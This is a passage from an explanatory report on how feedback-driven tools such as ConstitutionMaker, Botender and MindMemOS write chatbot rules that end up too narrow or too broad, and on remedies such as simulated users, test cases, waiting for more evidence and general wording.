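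Petridis and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a feature for ConstitutionMaker in which a language model would ask questions about a new rule and the tool would rewrite the rule from the answers. Their example questions, such as "Should I do anything differently, depending on the user's answers?", ask for more detail, so they help with vague rules. The budget rule is already detailed, so it needed a question that would broaden it, such as "Is there anything else the chatbot should find out first?"

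They also suggest a side conversation in which a second chatbot shows short snippets of chat that follow or break the rule. How much this helps depends on which snippets the second chatbot picks. If a snippet showed VacationBot asking only about money, it would follow the budget rule, and P7 might well have objected to it. If VacationBot also asked about dates and interests, the snippet would still follow the rule, but he would have seen nothing wrong. For the user with a nut allergy, a useful snippet would show the chatbot obeying the rule against walnut cake while offering almond biscuits.

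Each question interrupts the user, and some people have no answer ready. P9 didn't know why he disliked the reply about pizzerias until he saw a list of reasons, and a question might have given him a wish in the same way. A few wishes don't need a sentence. P13, for example, found it odd to describe reply length in words and imagined a slider instead. A slider leaves the model nothing to infer, but it only works for qualities the designer thought of in advance.

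### Feedback on a whole conversation

Like P8, P14 wanted to judge more than one reply at a time, giving feedback on "conversational arcs" with branches of the form "If the user does X, do Y. Otherwise, do Z". The "Otherwise" part helps set a rule's scope because the writer has to consider what should happen when the condition doesn't hold.

Petridis and colleagues also suggest that a language model could invent users and play them. In their example, a parent looking for a family holiday nearby talks to VacationBot for a fixed number of turns while the designer reads along, then criticises the replies afterwards. With several simulated users, P7 would have seen VacationBot ask each of them only about money. Simulated users could also reveal a rule that is too broad, if some of them don't need it.

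Longer conversations don't guarantee wider rules, though. Park and colleagues' VisionForge used five simulated conversations for the professor's chatbot, and its ban was still too narrow.

Another proposal is to have a model compare the rules in pairs and suggest a solution when two conflict. This would have caught P2's two rules about the number of recommendations, one of which was too general, but not the budget rule, which doesn't conflict with any other rule. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 for ten rules to 435 for thirty.

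### Showing cases that the rule misses

People are often better at judging an example than at describing what they want, and one tool uses this to look for rules that are worded too narrowly. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets members of a Discord server (an online community built around chat channels) write the rules for a shared bot together. Each rule has a trigger and an action, which correspond to condition and content. Before anyone can save a change, the system shows how the bot would reply to several invented messages.

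To find narrow wording, GPT-4.1 takes these steps:

1. It reads the trigger and action and infers the "broadest reasonable functional goal" behind them.
2. It marks phrases that limit the bot unnecessarily, and describes situations that fit the goal but that the phrases exclude.
3. It writes a chat message for such a situation, and the bot answers it under the current rule.
4. It keeps the case only if a person could see from the message and the reply that the bot fell short.

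A second, similar process looks for vague wording, and a third looks for harm to the community, such as replies that discourage newcomers. A final step picks the five most thought-provoking cases from all three processes.

Given the budget rule, the model might infer that the bot should find out what a traveller needs, and mark the phrase "their budget". It could then write a message from someone who wants to take their father, a wheelchair user, on holiday in August. VacationBot would ask how much they can spend, and P7 would see that the rule misses the family's other needs. This is close to the reverse of C3PO, since Botender could treat the rule against walnut cake as one that should also cover a request for almond biscuits.

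The inferred goal may be wrong, however, because the model receives only the trigger and action, not the exchange that led to them. From the wording of the budget rule alone, it could reasonably guess that the bot should recommend holidays people can afford. The cases would then be about exchange rates or daily allowances, and P7 might widen the rule in a direction he didn't care about. A tool like ConstitutionMaker could avoid some of this by also giving the model the reply he had praised.

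Botender also lets users save a case with a vote for or against the bot's reply, and it reruns all saved cases after each edit. If P7 had saved the reply he liked, the rerun would have shown that the other questions had disappeared. But Botender's bots handle one message at a time, so the system can't test a rule's effect over several turns.

Kuo and colleagues' example of narrow wording, a list of banned words, is over-specific because it misses related words, but it is also over-general because it catches legitimate uses. The search for narrow wording covers only situations the rule leaves out, so it would find only the missing words. The other two processes can turn up some over-general rules. One participant in the first study said the cases exposed "over-triggering", meaning that the bot replied when it shouldn't have.

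That study involved 90 people with experience of online communities. Each read one of nine rules, then five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases for the same rule. Most said that Botender's set revealed more problems. Participants also agreed more strongly that its individual cases revealed ways to improve the rule, with an average rating of 4.1 against 3.5, a difference that the researchers call significant but small. The participants had not written the rules, which the researchers had chosen to contain a variety of flaws. The results combine cases about narrow wording with the other two kinds, so they don't establish whether people recognised over-specific rules.

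In the second study, 31 people from six Discord servers used Botender for five days. They put 69 rules into use and saved 800 test cases, 95 per cent of which Botender had generated. Participants gave reasons for each edit they made to a proposal, citing specific cases for 59 per cent of the edits and general issues for 37 per cent. They rated the test cases an average of 6.31 on a seven-point scale for revealing opportunities to improve the bot.

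These figures show that people used the cases, partly because Botender requires a vote on at least one case before it saves an edit. The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the finished rules covered more of what the people who wrote them wanted. One participant said the cases showed that their descriptions of when the bot should reply were not detailed enough. That is the usual problem with vague rules, and fixing it makes a rule more specific.

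For each edit, the user has to read up to five more exchanges and then rewrite the rule by hand. Some participants had expected that voting against a reply would change the bot. Kuo and colleagues would like future versions to suggest new wording, but they advise against changing rules without people's involvement.

### Waiting for more evidence

A tool can also keep the feedback and wait for more before writing a rule. The additional feedback needs to be varied. In the worked example, praise for a question about dates eliminated the budget rule, which no amount of praise for budget questions could do.

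Inverse Constitutional AI, the method that Findeis and colleagues used to carry principles from GPT-4o to other models, waits until it has many choices before settling a principle's scope. A model proposes principles separately for each comparison between two replies. Software then groups similar principles, and the method keeps those that correctly predict many of the choices. Suppose P7 had chosen between two replies 20 times. In 12 of these pairs only one reply asked questions first, and he chose that reply 11 times. Three of the 11 asked about the budget. A principle about the budget would predict three choices correctly and none wrongly, while one about gathering context would predict 11 correctly and one wrongly. Subtracting wrong predictions from right ones, the general principle would score ten and the budget principle three.

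The narrow principle could still survive if the method grouped it with the general one and discarded the general one before testing. A principle can also predict choices well only because the comparisons are all alike. If every conversation had been about cheap weekend trips, the narrow principle might have done as well as the general one.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model infers a preference from each edit a user makes to a draft. For a new request, it combines the preferences from similar past contexts instead of relying on a single rule. The choice of contexts therefore largely determines when a preference applies, as a condition in a written rule would. With only one past edit, however, the system has nothing to combine, so a narrow reading of that edit remains narrow.

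Sometimes it is best not to write a rule from an unclear example. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes rules from its own attempts at a stream of questions, without user feedback. The model answers each question, then several rephrased versions of it. For questions with one right answer, it treats the most common answer as the good one, and if all the answers differ, it writes no rule. Otherwise, it compares a good attempt with a bad one and describes the difference. ConstitutionMaker has two other replies each time a user praises one, so it could make the same comparison. It could also write no rule when the praised reply differs from the others in too many ways.

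Evidence from many tasks can also show where a rule should not apply. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this with *MindMemOS*, a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that revised the written instructions of spreadsheet-editing agents after every 40 tasks. The table shows the share of 400 tasks the agents completed, averaged over three runs.

| Instructions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
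| None | 51.3% |
| The original instructions | 48.0% |
| Revised from records of past work | 55.3% |
| Revised from records of past work and their scores | 57.2% |

Like the budget rule, the original instructions did worse than no instructions. Liang, Cui and their co-workers suggest that untested instructions can contain unnecessary constraints. The revisions drew on recurring failures, such as an agent writing a formula into a cell and assuming the file now held the result, although its software does not calculate formulas. With the scores, the model learned to keep formulas when the user had asked for reusable ones, rather than drawing the tempting but over-general lesson to write plain numbers everywhere. It also learned to confirm which columns correspond by checking at least two examples before writing. The scores therefore helped, though the last two results are close enough that chance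 could explain the difference.

*MindMemOS* also merges memories after storing them, in a step called dreaming that looks for duplicates, contradictions and fragments that complement each other. Dreaming might join a rule about budgets to one about dates, but the test did not cover this. The test questions concerned contradictory facts, with the later one counted as correct, and dreaming raised accuracy from 37.7 to 45.9 per cent with GPT-4o mini and from 54.5 to 58.5 per cent with GPT-5 mini. For P2, favouring the later statement could discard his wish for a long list of hotels because he later wanted a single restaurant.

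Waiting for more complaints before storing a rule leaves the user with the fault for longer or makes them report it again. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, can't be expected to report several cakes first. A tool could immediately store the literal rule against walnut cake and keep a wider rule against nuts as a guess to check. This would at least prevent the mistake the user has already reported.

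### Sorting corrections by how long they should last

*MindMemOS* sorts corrections before it stores anything. It handles comments addressed to the memory system itself, and it also goes through recent sessions for remarks in which users corrected the agent's work. It gives each of these remarks one of three labels:

| Label | What the system stores | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-temporary | Nothing new, though it may correct or delete a memory that wrongly kept a one-off request | "Make this summary shorter, it has to fit on a slide" |
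| Scenario-specific | A memory with an explicit condition | "In emails to clients, leave out the jokes" |
| Long-term | A lasting fact, preference or constraint | "I'm allergic to nuts" |

The system then adds, updates or deletes a memory, or does nothing. The labels suit the notes in *The Memory Trap* well, where a user's request to prioritise speed on one chore usually became a permanent goal. TellOnce makes a similar decision about instructions meant for a single task.

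The system looks only for corrections when it reviews a session, so it would not have stored a memory from P7's praise. VacationBot would have kept asking all its questions, which is the best outcome P7 could have had. If he had turned the praise into an instruction to the memory system, a scenario-specific label would have given him much the same rule as before, with the condition "before providing vacation options" and only the budget in its content. A complaint about walnut cake would probably get the long-term label. That duration is right for someone with an allergy, but the rule would still be too narrow.

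The sorting therefore mostly guards against over-general rules, but another step might catch an over-specific one. Before changing anything, the system collects related memories. If the allergy is among them, the model could connect the complaint to it and write a rule about nuts.

The evidence for this part of *MindMemOS* is a single case, which the paper says does not establish a general gain. The model had to choose whether a woman with a free Saturday afternoon would accept an invitation to browse a thrift shop and have coffee with a friend, with no fixed end, or one to a board-game afternoon with two or three friends. The stored memories recorded that she wanted more company and flexible plans, and the model wrongly chose the board games. After the feedback step, the memories also covered her dislike of rigid group plans and included advice on how to word her preferences to friends.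 The model then chose the thrift shop.

The system attached a condition to the advice about wording but not to the underlying preference for flexible, low-pressure plans. If it had limited the preference to messages to friends, the model could have failed to apply it to the invitation. The system set the scope correctly here, but estimating how often it does so would require a collection of such cases with the correct labels fixed in advance.

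If the system labels a lasting wish as temporary, the user has to repeat it in the next session, which is the problem these tools were meant to solve. If it labels a temporary wish as lasting, that wish can affect every later task. The system sorts remarks in the background after the conversation, so it can't ask the user which kind each one was.

### Telling the model to generalise

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to write general rules, as Bell and colleagues did. This requires no extra work from the user and directly addresses over-specific rules.

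The rules in Zheng and colleagues' system show how a model can write a general rule and keep the original case as an example. In one problem, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas, each cut into eight slices, and the task is to find how many slices each person gets. From a good and a bad attempt, the model wrote a rule beginning "Divide the total quantity by the number of recipients". It added that the count must include everyone, with Henry and his friends as an example in brackets. The budget rule could likewise read "Find out what the traveller needs before suggesting a holiday (for example, their budget)." The example keeps the rule concrete, while "for example" makes clear that the model can ask about other needs too.

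The same pair of attempts also produced a rule that warns against dividing by the number of "friends" without counting the person who invited them. This rule fits far fewer problems. So a model can write a broad rule and a narrow one from the same evidence in a single step.

Zheng and colleagues also tested stored rules that were a poor match for the question. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on school mathematics and open-ended questions about finance. The finance score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer.

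| Rules given to the model | Mathematics, correct answers | Finance score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary model) | 82.49% | 0.2251 |
| Those most similar to the question | 87.49% | 0.2863 |
| A random selection | 87.41% | 0.2665 |
| As many as fit in the prompt | 87.34% | 0.2596 |

In mathematics, random rules worked almost as well as matched ones, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the principles of reasoning apply to almost any problem. In finance, matching the rules to the question made a clear difference. The ordinary model also lacked the system's repeated attempts at each question, so the first row doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The experiment varied which rules the model received, not how they were worded, so it didn't test breadth. Still, it is a reason not to rely on mathematics when testing a prompt that asks for general rules. Requests to a personal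 chatbot are more like the finance questions, where a rule that doesn't fit can do harm.

An instruction to generalise also adds no information about the user. It makes every rule broader, which helps where the model's rules tend to be too narrow and hurts where they are already too broad. A user who only dislikes walnut cake may no longer be offered any dessert with nuts, and the notes about skipping confirmation, nearly all of which were already too broad, would become even broader.

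A more careful prompt could treat a rule's condition and its content differently. The budget rule had a sensible condition but needed wider content, while the notes about confirmation should have kept the condition they lost. The prompt could therefore tell the model to describe the wanted behaviour generally but keep every limit the user expressed on when it applies. This would not help with a prohibition such as the one against walnut cake, because moving a few words turns its content into a condition. The tool would still have to ask about the allergy.
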